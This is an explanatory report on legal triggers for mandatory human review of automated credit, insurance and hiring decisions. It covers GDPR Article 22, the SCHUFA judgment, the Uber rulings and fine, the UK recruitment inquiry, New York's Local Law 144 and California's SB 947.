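# Fixed triggers for mandatory human review of automated decisions in credit, insurance and employment

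## What a review trigger is and what it is meant to achieve

Banks, insurers and employers use software to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, what a policy costs and whose job application goes further. Many laws require them to have a person review some of these decisions. A trigger is the condition that creates this obligation. For example, a lender may have to review a refusal because no employee took part in it, or because the applicant asked for a review. A fixed trigger is set in advance and applies to every case that meets it. The main alternative is a standard, which is a legal test, such as "appropriate oversight", whose requirements depend on the circumstances.

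### One loan application

Suppose a woman applies on a bank's website for a loan of €10,000. She enters her income, job and rent, and the bank buys her repayment history from a credit reference agency. A statistical model turns these data into a score, a number that represents how likely she is to repay. She gets the loan if her score is above a threshold the bank has chosen, and is refused if it is below. The bank then sends her a notice of the decision, and if she is refused she may be able to appeal. Often another firm built the model. That firm is then the developer, and the bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system to make or support decisions.

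A person can enter this sequence at several points. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies these roles by what would happen if the person were absent. If a refusal does not count until an underwriter (the employee who assesses lending risks) signs it, the underwriter is a gate, because there is no decision without the signature. If refusals go out automatically but a supervisor has an hour to withdraw one, the supervisor is a switch. A mandatory sign-off is still a gate even if it has become routine and gets little attention, because the term describes only the person's position in the process.

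Other people influence the process without acting on an individual applicant's case. The staff who chose the threshold affected her result before she applied. An auditor who reads last month's refusals may get the threshold changed, which helps next month's applicants but doesn't change her result.

*Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) distinguishes human review mainly by whether it happens before or after a decision takes effect. A person who must review the decision before it takes effect is "in the loop", and a person who reviews it only afterwards is "out of the loop". Earlier review can spare a loan applicant a mistaken refusal, whereas later review, such as an appeal, begins when she already lacks the money, and usually only if she asks for it.

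A refusal is a solely automated decision if nobody has a real part in the outcome between the application form and the refusal notice. Having a real part means carrying out meaningful human review, which requires the authority, information and time to change the outcome. An underwriter who signs four hundred refusals in an hour does not have enough time for meaningful review.

### Five conditions

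The simplest trigger is that no person took part: a website turns down an online credit application and no employee has seen it.

A second kind of trigger applies when the software's output largely settles the decision, even if a person makes the final one. The Law Society of Ireland's *Ruling to concern service-providers using AI* (2024) reports a case of this type from the EU's highest court, involving a German credit agency whose scores lenders "drew strongly" on.

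Lawmakers can also require human involvement in every decision of a certain kind. Lazcoz and de Hert cite an example from the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on artificial intelligence, in which only a human may reject an application for social security benefits. In the White Paper's example of review on request, software may refuse a credit card application, but the applicant must be able to get a human review afterwards. Finally, the trigger can be a score. A lender might approve everyone who scores above 700, refuse everyone below 600 and send the cases in between, called the referral range, to an underwriter.

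These conditions differ in how easily the bank, or a regulator, can tell that a case meets them. A score range is the easiest, since the computer can check it as soon as the score exists. The kind of decision is nearly as easy to identify, and so is a request once it arrives. Whether a person took part is harder to establish, because someone has to decide how much participation counts. The weight given to the score is the hardest to judge, because it depends on how underwriters use the score, which the bank can learn only by studying their decisions over time.

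### Rules and standards

Choosing between a fixed trigger and a looser test is a case of the choice between rules and standards, an old problem in legal theory that Kaplow (1992) analysed in economic terms in *Rules Versus Standards*. For Kaplow, the content of a rule is set before people act, while the content of a standard is set afterwards, when a court or other adjudicator applies it to what they did. Rules typically cost more to create, because someone has to work out their content in advance. Standards tend to cost more to use, because people must guess what the law will require of them and an adjudicator must later decide.

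In lending, "an underwriter shall examine every application scoring between 600 and 700" is a rule. Choosing those two numbers requires a study of repayment data, but a clerk or a computer can then apply them at almost no cost. "The bank shall exercise appropriate oversight of its scoring" is a standard. It is quick to draft, but every bank must then pay lawyers to work out what it means. The lawmaker pays for drafting once, while applying the law costs money with each decision, so a rule is cheaper overall when there are many decisions. Kaplow adds that when people can find out cheaply how a rule applies to them, they are more likely to act on it than on a standard whose content is determined later.

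The drawback is that fixed triggers can miss cases that nobody foresaw. Suppose the credit agency has merged the applicant's file with that of a stranger who has the same name and large debts. Her score comes out at 480, far below the referral range, so no underwriter looks at it, although one would probably spot the mistake in minutes. Meanwhile, the rule sends the underwriter many applications at 650 that have no problems to find. A score range works as a safeguard only if the score is a fair guide to which cases are doubtful. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns against relying on this. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists as a flawed assumption the idea that systems will hand atypical cases to a person, when many have no mechanism for doing so.

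Kaplow does not treat this bad fit as inevitable in a rule. He argues that how finely a law distinguishes between cases is a separate question from whether its content is set before or after the act, and he restated this distinction in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). A lawmaker could add a second trigger for any file with conflicting records. This would catch the merged file, but it would make the rule longer and more expensive to write, and the rule would still miss any case the drafters had not thought of.

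Real laws often blur the line between rules and standards. A statute may fix when a review must happen but use a standard for its quality, by requiring that the review be "meaningful". It may also state a trigger so vaguely that nobody knows in advance whether a case meets it. The earliest European provisions had this second problem to some extent.

### The French law of 1978 and the directive of 1995

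*Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) traces the idea in data protection law to a French statute of 6 January 1978. Article 2 of the final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), says that no court decision involving a judgement of human conduct may be based on an automated process that describes the person's profile or personality. For administrative and private decisions, it forbids such a process only as the *sole* basis, so a bank could use a computer profile as long as something else also entered the decision. Article 3 gives people the right to know and to contest the information and reasoning behind automated results that an organisation holds against them.

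The statute requires a bank that wants to use a profile to add some other basis for its decision. An employee's judgement is the obvious one, although the statute does not order the bank to carry out a review.

Portugal and Spain passed comparable provisions in 1991 and 1992, and the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 95/46/EC* (1995) then extended the model to the whole EU. Article 15, which Bygrave quotes, required member states to grant every person a right not to be subject to certain decisions. The right covered decisions that produced legal effects or significantly affected the person, and that were based solely on automated processing of data meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work.

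The trigger changed from draft to draft. The 1990 version stayed close to the French wording. The 1992 version covered only adverse decisions, meaning decisions against the person concerned. In the Commission's example, a bank could approve a loan applicant on her score alone, but if the score was negative it had to protect her interests, for instance by withholding its answer until it had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. The final text dropped the word "adversely", though Bygrave thinks it extremely doubtful that Article 15 covered purely beneficial decisions. An exception for contracts preserved much of the earlier scheme by letting a firm decide by machine if it gave the applicant what she had asked for, or if it had suitable safeguards, such as arrangements for her to put her point of view.

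Bygrave compared the right to a house of cards because it depended on several conditions and collapsed if any of them failed. On his reading, Article 15 covers an automated refusal based on a customer's payment history, but not a cash machine's refusal of a withdrawal from an empty account, which involves no evaluation of the customer's character. The word "solely" was harder to interpret. Read strictly, it would exclude every decision, since people write the programs, so Bygrave took it to mean that no person actively exercises any real influence on the outcome. A successful objection only required the firm to look critically at the criteria behind the decision, not to change them.

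The directive let countries choose between a trigger that operates automatically and one that requires a request from the person affected. Belgium prohibited the decisions that Article 15 described, while Norway left it to each person to invoke the right. Lazcoz and de Hert describe Article 15 as rarely enforced and easily circumvented, but the Future of Privacy Forum (2022) notes that its core survives in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's current data protection law.

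### What review is for

The two oldest purposes of human review are to let people be heard and to keep decision-makers responsible. Both appear in the Commission's reasons for Article 15, which had little to do with accuracy. In 1990 the Commission wrote that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and that they lose this chance when an institution decides on their "data shadow" alone. In 1992 it added that decision-makers might give too much weight to a result with an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character" and so abdicate responsibility. The EDPS, writing thirty years later, devotes more space to correcting errors and preventing discrimination.

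It is easy to run these four purposes together, and a review that serves one of them may do little for the others.

To correct errors, a reviewer needs information that the model lacked, for example from a payslip or a phone call to the credit agency, and has to see the cases the model got wrong. Review on request is poor at finding those cases. Lazcoz and de Hert cite the legal scholar Reuben Binns, who points out that people whom a system wrongly favours have no reason to complain, so the only errors the reviewer sees are wrongful refusals. Among people wrongly refused, those with time and money are also more likely to challenge the decision successfully.

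Discrimination is even harder to catch one file at a time. One woman's refusal may look reasonable, but a pattern appears when someone compares thousands of refusals. In the loan example, the auditor, rather than the underwriter, is in a position to make that comparison.

Being heard is a different aim, because a review can achieve it without changing the refusal. Bygrave sets two conditions. The applicant must be able to give her view before the decision is final, and the people formally responsible must receive it and take it into account. An underwriter who checks every refusal well, but without getting the applicant's view, does not meet these conditions.

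Lazcoz and de Hert consider responsibility the main reason for involving a person at all, since someone must be able to answer for what the organisation did. However, the EDPS cautions that adding a human should not serve to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. An underwriter who has no time to read a case and no power to reject the system's decision can do little except take the blame.

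### Reach, change rate and net effect

Triggers can be compared by their reach, change rate and net effect. Reach is the share of relevant automated decisions that a trigger sends to a person. The change rate is the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes. Net effect is the number of errors that review corrects minus the number it introduces.

In this invented example, a trigger with greater reach has a smaller net effect. A bank's software refuses 4,000 applicants in a year. Under a request trigger, 200 of them ask for a review, so reach is 5 per cent of refusals. The reviewers reverse 50 of the 200, a change rate of 25 per cent. Of those reversals, 40 are right and 10 give loans to people who will default, so the net effect is 30. If the law instead requires a person to check every refusal, reach rises to 100 per cent, but the hurried reviewers reverse only 80 refusals, a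 change rate of 2 per cent. Of those reversals, 45 are right and 35 are wrong, so the net effect falls to 10.

Each measure also has a weakness. Reach depends on which decisions are counted. If the bank also approved 6,000 people, 200 reviews are 5 per cent of the refusals but only 2 per cent of all decisions. In a referral range the software may issue no decision, so a change rate is meaningless unless the bank records what the model would have decided. A low change rate may mean that the software is good, or that the reviewers suffer from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The EDPS argues that when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated.

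Net effect is closest to what the EDPS calls "effective" oversight, which it defines as involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. It is also the hardest to measure, because it requires knowing which decisions were wrong. A bank can see whether the people it approved repay, but a mistaken refusal does not show up in its figures unless someone re-examines the applicant's file or lends her the money anyway.

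## Review when no person takes part in the decision

The best-known trigger of this kind is Article 22 of the GDPR. It prohibits, with exceptions, certain decisions in which no person took part. This gives firms a reason to involve a person, although the article does not directly require them to review anything. Most disputes about it concern how much that person has to do.

### What Article 22 covers

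Article 22(1) of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, 2016) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based "solely on automated processing", including profiling, if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Profiling is the automated evaluation of personal characteristics, such as how reliably someone repays debts.

The online loan refusal from the previous section meets each of these conditions. In *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, the lawyer Thomas Helbing interprets a decision as requiring at least some evaluation of the person. The refusal qualifies because a credit model evaluates the applicant, unlike a door lock that only compares a fingerprint with a stored copy. The refusal also rests solely on automated processing, since no employee saw it.

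The condition about effects is vaguer. A legal effect changes someone's rights, for example by ending a contract. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a "similarly significant" effect, as the law firm TLT notes in *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*. Software that chooses which advertisement a person sees generally does not have a significant enough effect, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026).

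The DPO Centre's *Article 22* reproduces the three exceptions in Article 22(2). A firm may leave the decision to software if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. A bank would probably rely on the contract exception. But an underwriter could make the same decision more slowly, so it is debatable whether automation is necessary for the loan or only cheaper for the bank.

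A firm that relies on contract or consent must still have a person intervene if the applicant asks. Clifford, Goldenfein and colleagues point out in *A Right of Social Dialogue on Automated Decision-Making* that a platform cannot escape this duty by making workers waive the right in its terms of service.

Article 22(1) uses the word "right", which left unclear whether a person had to invoke it. Belgium and Norway had answered that question differently under the 1995 directive. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, settled it in 2023. According to the law firm Bristows, in *Who is making the (automated) decisions*, the court read Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. A bank's automated refusal can therefore break the law even if the applicant never challenges it.

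### How much a reviewer has to do

Suppose the bank gives a clerk a daily list of the refusals its software proposes, and the clerk takes a few minutes to open it and click "confirm all". On a literal reading of Article 22, the decisions are no longer based *solely* on automated processing, so the article does not apply and the bank does not need an exception.

This would leave the applicant worse off than if the bank relied on the contract exception and admitted that its software decided alone. She could then demand that a person look at her case. With the clerk in place, she loses that right and gets nothing useful in return.

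EU regulators stated in guidelines revised in February 2018 that a firm cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, quotes these guidelines in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. Under the guidelines, someone who routinely applies automatically generated profiles without influencing the result does not count as involved. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The regulators also expect the firm to record how much people take part and at what stage.

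The AEPD turned this into a checklist that begins with whether the reviewer has the power to alter the outcome. A prison officer handling a parole file lacks that power if he can change neither the algorithm's prediction of reoffending nor the resulting decision. The reviewer also needs training in the subject and in the system's limits, and enough independence to disagree. An employer can undermine that independence, for instance by capping the number of outputs a reviewer may dispute.

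The remaining items on the list are practical. The procedure must let the reviewer step in before the decision affects the person, with the necessary information, tools and time. The AEPD calculates that someone who has to check 100 reports of 100 pages each in a day must read about 21 pages a minute. That is too fast for a real review, whatever the reviewer's authority or training.

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, looked more closely at the reviewer's working conditions in its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). In one example, monitoring software emails a manager that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong employee, but nobody has shown him how to correct the system, so he can't overrule it even though he may be entitled to. In another example, an intermediary that assesses insurance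 claims tells its reviewers not to decide in policyholders' favor too often, which gives them a reason not to disagree with the software even though they know how.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also wanted reviewers to be free to use information that the algorithm lacks. For example, software might flag an employee for clocking in late, while a colleague would know that the employee had a dentist appointment. A reviewer who may look only at the software's figures can add little, and the draft warns that a decision reviewed this way could still count as solely automated.

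The draft suggests that firms ask reviewers to decide some cases before they see the algorithm's output. Comparing these decisions with those made after seeing the output would provide evidence of how much influence the reviewers have. If reviewers often disagree with the software when they decide first but almost never when they see its answer first, the output is probably influencing their decisions. The draft also proposes mixing randomly chosen cases with the ones the algorithm selected, so that reviewers cannot assume that every file is suspect.

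The Dutch Data Protection Authority published its final guidance in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) lists monitoring override rates among the authority's demands. Override rates are the same as change rates and are just as ambiguous when low.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), which announced the guidance, confirmed that meaningful human intervention takes a decision outside Article 22. It left the question of when a decision significantly affects someone for later work.

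In Kaplow's terms, Article 22 is a rule whose key word regulators have defined by a standard. The Spanish and Dutch authorities can only tell a firm what to examine, even though the trigger looks fixed because a person either took part or did not. The Dutch draft states that it is not a checklist and that there is no ideal amount of time per case. A bank can follow all this advice and still not know whether a court would accept that its underwriters took part in the decision.

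### The SCHUFA judgment

The tests above assume that one organisation makes the decision, but in lending, one firm often calculates the score and another uses it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the credit information agency involved, the CJEU had to decide which firm makes the automated decision.

Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* describes a consumer who did not get a loan because of his SCHUFA score. The consumer asked for information about the logic behind the score and for the deletion of his data. The administrative court in Wiesbaden then asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

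The CJEU rejected the ordinary view that the score is preparation and the bank makes the decision, because this would leave a gap in protection. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's concern that Article 22 could be circumvented if only the bank's act counted as the decision. The agency could then say that it had refused nobody a loan, and the bank could point to an employee who had signed the refusal.

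The court therefore applied the conditions of Article 22(1) to the score. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability. The calculation was automated and a form of profiling. To assess the score's effect on the consumer, the court relied on the finding that a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". It concluded that the agency makes an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on its score to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person.

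After the judgment, an employee's signature on a refusal is a much weaker defence for lenders. According to the National Law Review's summary, Article 22 covers a score that in practice makes the person ineligible and leads the lender to refuse, even if the refusal isn't automatic. A lender that wants to keep its scoring supplier outside Article 22 has to show that its underwriters sometimes lend to people with poor scores, for reasons they can explain. Otherwise the supplier or the lender needs one of the article's three exceptions.

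The judgment set no threshold for how often a lender must refuse applicants with poor scores before it is drawing strongly on the score. The phrase "in almost all cases" described the facts before the court. A bank that refuses 97 per cent of such applicants probably does draw strongly on the score. At 70 per cent this is much less clear, especially if most of those applicants would also have failed on income. The refusal rate alone does not show whether a bank defers to the score or its underwriters independently reach the same conclusion.

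Another difficulty is that an agency's legal position now depends on how its customers use its scores. If two banks buy the same score for the same person and only one relies on it heavily, the agency has made an automated decision in that transaction but only supplied information in the other. The agency may not know how heavily each bank relies on the score. It is also unclear who should provide the human reviewer, since the agency understands the score but the bank knows the applicant.

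The CJEU also left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised this kind of scoring, as the law firm Michalsons explains. Thomas Helbing notes that the CJEU did rule that national law under the second exception must not settle the balance between the parties' interests in advance.

### The Amsterdam rulings on Uber and Ola

While the SCHUFA case was pending, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered human reviewers who take part in name only. In April 2023 it ruled in several cases that drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. The drivers wanted the companies to explain decisions about their work. The GDPR gives people a right to information about the logic of automated decisions that fall under Article 22, so the drivers had to show that nobody had taken a real part in those decisions.

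In one case, Uber dismissed drivers for alleged fraud. The company said that software had only flagged the drivers and that employees in Kraków had then examined the signals. A lower court accepted this as sufficient human involvement in 2021, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that Uber had not shown that the employees' role was much more than symbolic, partly because the drivers had no chance to give their side. It ordered Uber to explain the decisions.

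In the Ola case, the court required the company to provide information about its use of fraud probability scores and earnings profiles, which influenced how it allocated work and penalties.

Two courts looked at the same review team and reached opposite conclusions. Neither could easily tell how carefully employees in another country had read each file. The Court of Appeal asked Uber, which had the records, to prove that its reviewers made a real difference to the decisions, so the company would lose if the evidence was unclear. This approach seems more workable, because a dismissed driver cannot see how the reviewers in Kraków handled the file.

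Clifford and colleagues argue that the Uber and Ola litigation exposed problems in how Article 22 is drafted. They still see the article as a useful tool for platform workers, partly because it applies whether or not a driver is legally an employee. Labour law often depends on employee status, which platforms dispute.

### The €825 million fine

The largest penalty under Article 22 came from a separate complaint about Uber. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to France's data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes how the French authority passed the case to its Dutch counterpart because Uber's main European establishment is in Amsterdam. The Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026.

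According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's system blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Suspected fraud led to temporary deactivation. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the system looked for unnecessary detours that raised the fare and for drivers who accepted trips they did not mean to complete. A low customer rating also led to temporary deactivation, which became permanent if the low ratings persisted.

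The Dutch authority found that no person was involved in these decisions. It considered the effect significant because a blocked driver could no longer earn money through Uber. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

Uber disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it did not make them permanent without human review. It also called the fine disproportionate, because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) carried a statement in which the company said it had ended the temporary fraud process in 2021 and ratings-based deactivations in 2022.

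The figure of 126 helps Uber less than it appears to, because it covers only one year of a five-year period and excludes everyone the system suspended for suspected fraud. Even if Uber proved that a person had approved every permanent deactivation, it would still have to defend the temporary ones by arguing that losing access to work for a short time is not a significant effect, or that an exception applied. The first argument has some force for a suspension of an hour but very little for one of several weeks.

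Uber has appealed, and as of 8 October 2026 there was no final court decision, so the amount of the fine may well change. PPC Land puts it at about 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025; the GDPR allows up to 4 per cent. The published summary does not divide the fine between the automated decisions and the failure to inform drivers, so nobody outside the case can tell how much of it was for the lack of human review. Uber is also still contesting two Dutch fines, from 2023 and 2024, that arose from the same French complaint.

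The fine is a narrower precedent than its size suggests. The Kraków case depended on whether employees had done enough, but the authority's position in imposing the fine is that no employee did anything. Its decision therefore gives little guidance to a company whose staff look at each case for thirty seconds.

### The UK inquiry into recruitment

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, examined employers that use tools to score job applicants. In *Meaningful human involvement*, it reports that most employers believed their tools only supported human decisions, but evidence indicated that in practice they were making solely automated ones. The ICO drew on what employers told it and on evidence of how hiring managers worked, and supplemented this with a roundtable of interested organisations and research into public attitudes.

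The employers generally required hiring managers to look at the scores on a dashboard and choose by hand who would go to the next stage. But managers had many applications to get through, so they concentrated on the top of the list. The ICO frequently saw evidence that they were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

In an example from the report, a tool marks each job applicant red, amber or green, and a manager is trained to review every application. She reads the green applications closely, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The successful candidate received meaningful human review, but the ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked to reject each one.

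An organisation has to ask whether a person takes part in the decision about each candidate, not just once for its whole procedure. The candidates who most need the reviewer's attention are the least likely to get it. The ICO also rejects the argument that people took part by designing the tool. The designers did this work long before any particular candidate applied and could not influence her result. Bygrave had read "solely" in much the same way under the 1995 directive.

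The inquiry is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is. The ICO describes human involvement in terms such as "most employers" and "frequently", without counts, and the employers it dealt with already used these tools. It also cites a survey from Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37 per cent of 1,000 HR and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely. These answers were self-reported, and since many employers in the inquiry misjudged their own procedures, the true share could be higher.

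UK law has written the test into statute. Article 22A of the UK GDPR, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. The ICO asks whether someone can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it.

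The ICO lets an employer that fails this test either arrange meaningful human involvement for every candidate or accept that its decisions are automated and apply the legal safeguards for them. An employer that takes the second option can reject thousands of people by software and still comply, so better compliance with this trigger may not mean that people review more decisions.

### Credit cases and the proposed amendment

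Cases involving credit have been smaller, and several concerned a failure to explain decisions. In 2023 Berlin's data protection commissioner fined a bank €300,000 over the automatic rejection of a credit card application. The applicant, who had a good credit score and a regular high income, asked why he had been rejected, but the bank gave him only general information about its scoring. In a similar case in 2025, Hamburg's commissioner fined a financial company €492,000. Its software had rejected customers with good credit records, and the company had not properly explained the refusals when they asked.

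In both cases, the regulator punished the firm because it could not or would not tell the customer what had happened, not simply because it had left the decision to software. A reviewer who had opened the file might have noticed that a solvent applicant had been turned down, but anyone who had tried to write an honest explanation might have noticed it too.

Other authorities have gone further since the SCHUFA judgment. PPC Land reports that Austria's data protection authority held automated credit scoring indicators unlawful under Article 22 in September 2025. In November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain how it calculates individual scores. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes. Article 22 now affects firms that would not think of themselves as lenders.

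The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law from November 2025, would replace the right in Article 22 with a list of conditions under which a firm may decide by software alone. It would also make clear that a firm may do so even if a person could have made the decision. This would remove the main doubt about the contract exception, because a bank would no longer have to explain why an underwriter could not have handled the loan. In August 2026 the change was still a proposal.

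According to PPC Land, the Uber case would have looked different under the proposed text. That is plausible, since Uber could have argued more easily that its contracts with drivers required automatic checks. It would still have needed to meet one of the listed conditions and provide any safeguards attached to it. The amendment would make automation easier to justify, but it would not settle how much a reviewer must do for a decision to count as human.

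### Compliance and the quality of decisions

These cases suggest that firms often get the trigger wrong, nearly always by overestimating human involvement. Uber regarded the Kraków team as sufficient review, and the UK employers thought their managers were deciding. Some firms may have known that the involvement was inadequate, but the recruitment findings suggest that many did not. Organisations tend to judge human involvement by their written procedures, while regulators who examine the work find people clicking through a list.

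Regulators act too rarely and too slowly for their cases to show how many firms are in this position. The French drivers complained in 2020 about practices that Uber says it ended in 2021 and 2022, and the fine came in 2026. The drivers had the support of an organisation, which most rejected loan or job applicants do not. According to PPC Land, only 0.03 per cent of Dutch cases between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine, and firms have overturned or are challenging close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines that regulators have announced. A lack of cases against an industry is therefore weak evidence that it complies.

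The cases provide almost no evidence on whether human review improves decisions, because the law does not require that question to be settled. To find an infringement, the Dutch authority had to establish that software had blocked drivers without a person's involvement, but not which drivers had really taken detours to raise the fare. The infringement would be the same whether most of them had, so that a careful reviewer would have confirmed nearly every suspension, or the software had mistaken roadworks for fraud on a large scale.

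The refusals in Berlin and Hamburg come closest to being evidence of error, because the applicants' good credit records make them look wrong. But the regulator learned of these cases through complaints, and people with good credit records have the most reason to complain, so the cases cannot be used to estimate the error rate among all refusals.

Uber says that its current policies include human reviews and a way for drivers to dispute suspensions. If outsiders had figures on how many suspensions its reviewers reverse, they could calculate a change rate. Measuring the net effect would also require someone independent to re-examine a random sample of cases, including those in which the reviewer agreed with the software. Neither the GDPR's trigger nor the decisions enforcing it require a company to arrange that.

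## Review when the software's output weighs heavily in the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR stops applying once a person takes a real part in a decision. But someone can take a real part and still follow the software nearly every time. An influence test covers such cases because it is based on how much the output counted, whoever made the final decision. The CJEU moved towards such a test in the SCHUFA case, when it treated a credit score as a decision because lenders drew strongly on it. In the United States, lawmakers have written influence tests into several laws.

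It is hard to prove how much the software's output influenced a decision, so whether review is required depends largely on who has to judge that influence and what happens when evidence is missing.

### Four wordings

| Law | Words of the test | Definition | Main duties that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions | The output is the only factor, outweighs each other factor, or overrules other conclusions | Yearly bias audit, notices |
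| California privacy rules | "replace" or "substantially replace" human decisions | The firm decides without human involvement | Risk assessment, notice, opt-out or appeal |
| California SB 947 | "primarily relies" | None | Corroboration before discipline or dismissal |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | "materially influence" | The output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome | Notices, and review if the person asks |

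Only SB 947 makes influence a direct trigger for human review. The other three laws use it to determine which tools they cover.

Suppose a retailer receives 300 applications for a job. Software scores each applicant, and a hiring manager sees the scores, reads some of the résumés and interviews 20 people. Whether the law covers the software depends on which state the manager is in.

California's privacy rules do not cover a decision just because the software's output weighs heavily in it. Littler Mendelson's *California's Long-Awaited Final Regulations On Automated Decisionmaking Create New Compliance Challenges* (2025) quotes their definition, which includes technology that "substantially" replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) explains that the rules define substantial replacement as using the output to make a significant decision without human involvement.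 A person counts as involved if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

This is close to the European test of meaningful involvement, and it raises the same problem the UK inquiry into recruitment found. The manager probably counts as involved for the 20 candidates she interviewed, but not for the applicants whose résumés she never opened.

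The California rules exempt non-profits and most small firms, and their list of significant decisions leaves out insurance. Their duties for automated decision tools start on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's law.

### New York's self-assessed test

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, is the best available test of an influence trigger because it has been in use the longest. It applies to software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for a job or promotion. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates, but the law does not require anyone to review a rejection.

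These duties apply only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" discretionary decision-making. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection narrowed this phrase in its rules to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgment.

Comparing weights works well enough if the retailer adds up points, with 50 for the software's score and 25 each for the interview and the work sample, but most hiring managers do not decide this way. If the manager says the interview mattered more to her than the score, there are no figures to check this against, and she may not know whether it is true. The employer makes this assessment privately and has an obvious reason to conclude that the score was only one factor.

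Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, examined how employers had responded. They had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers and record how easily a job applicant could find and use them. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5 per cent, and transparency notices from 13.

These counts do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool doesn't weigh heavily enough for the law to apply, or may be ignoring the law. An outsider can't tell which is true, a condition the study calls "null compliance".

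Nearly all the audits that employers did publish reported impact ratios above 0.8, so the tool favoured the disadvantaged group more than four-fifths as often as the most favoured group. In US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a poor result could also reconsider whether the law covered its tool. Wright and colleagues suggest that this discretion may explain the high ratios.

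The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline did not reach the department. The auditors also repeated the department's check of 32 companies and found at least 17 potential cases of non-compliance, whereas the department had found one case.

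The word "potential" matters because the auditors could not observe how the companies' managers used their tools either. Still, a gap of this size suggests that the department was not looking hard. Complaints were unlikely to make up for this. An applicant has little reason to complain about software she doesn't know about, and an employer that has decided the law does not cover its tool won't send her the notice that would tell her.

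As a result, nobody can calculate the reach of New York's trigger. The published audits show how many employers accepted that the law covered them, but there is no count of the employers it should have covered. The city's experience is evidence against letting firms judge for themselves how much software influences their decisions when they are unlikely to be checked. It is weaker evidence against influence tests that a regulator enforces properly.

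### SB 947 and the duty to corroborate

California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, covers discipline and dismissal. From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must corroborate its output with other evidence.

Suppose warehouse software reports that a packer works too slowly. Her manager may not dismiss her on the report alone. If the report is his main reason for dismissing her, he must look for other evidence. He might find that her supervisor had also noticed the problem, or that her conveyor belt had been broken for a week. If he is dismissing her for theft and the report is only a minor reason, he does not have to corroborate it.

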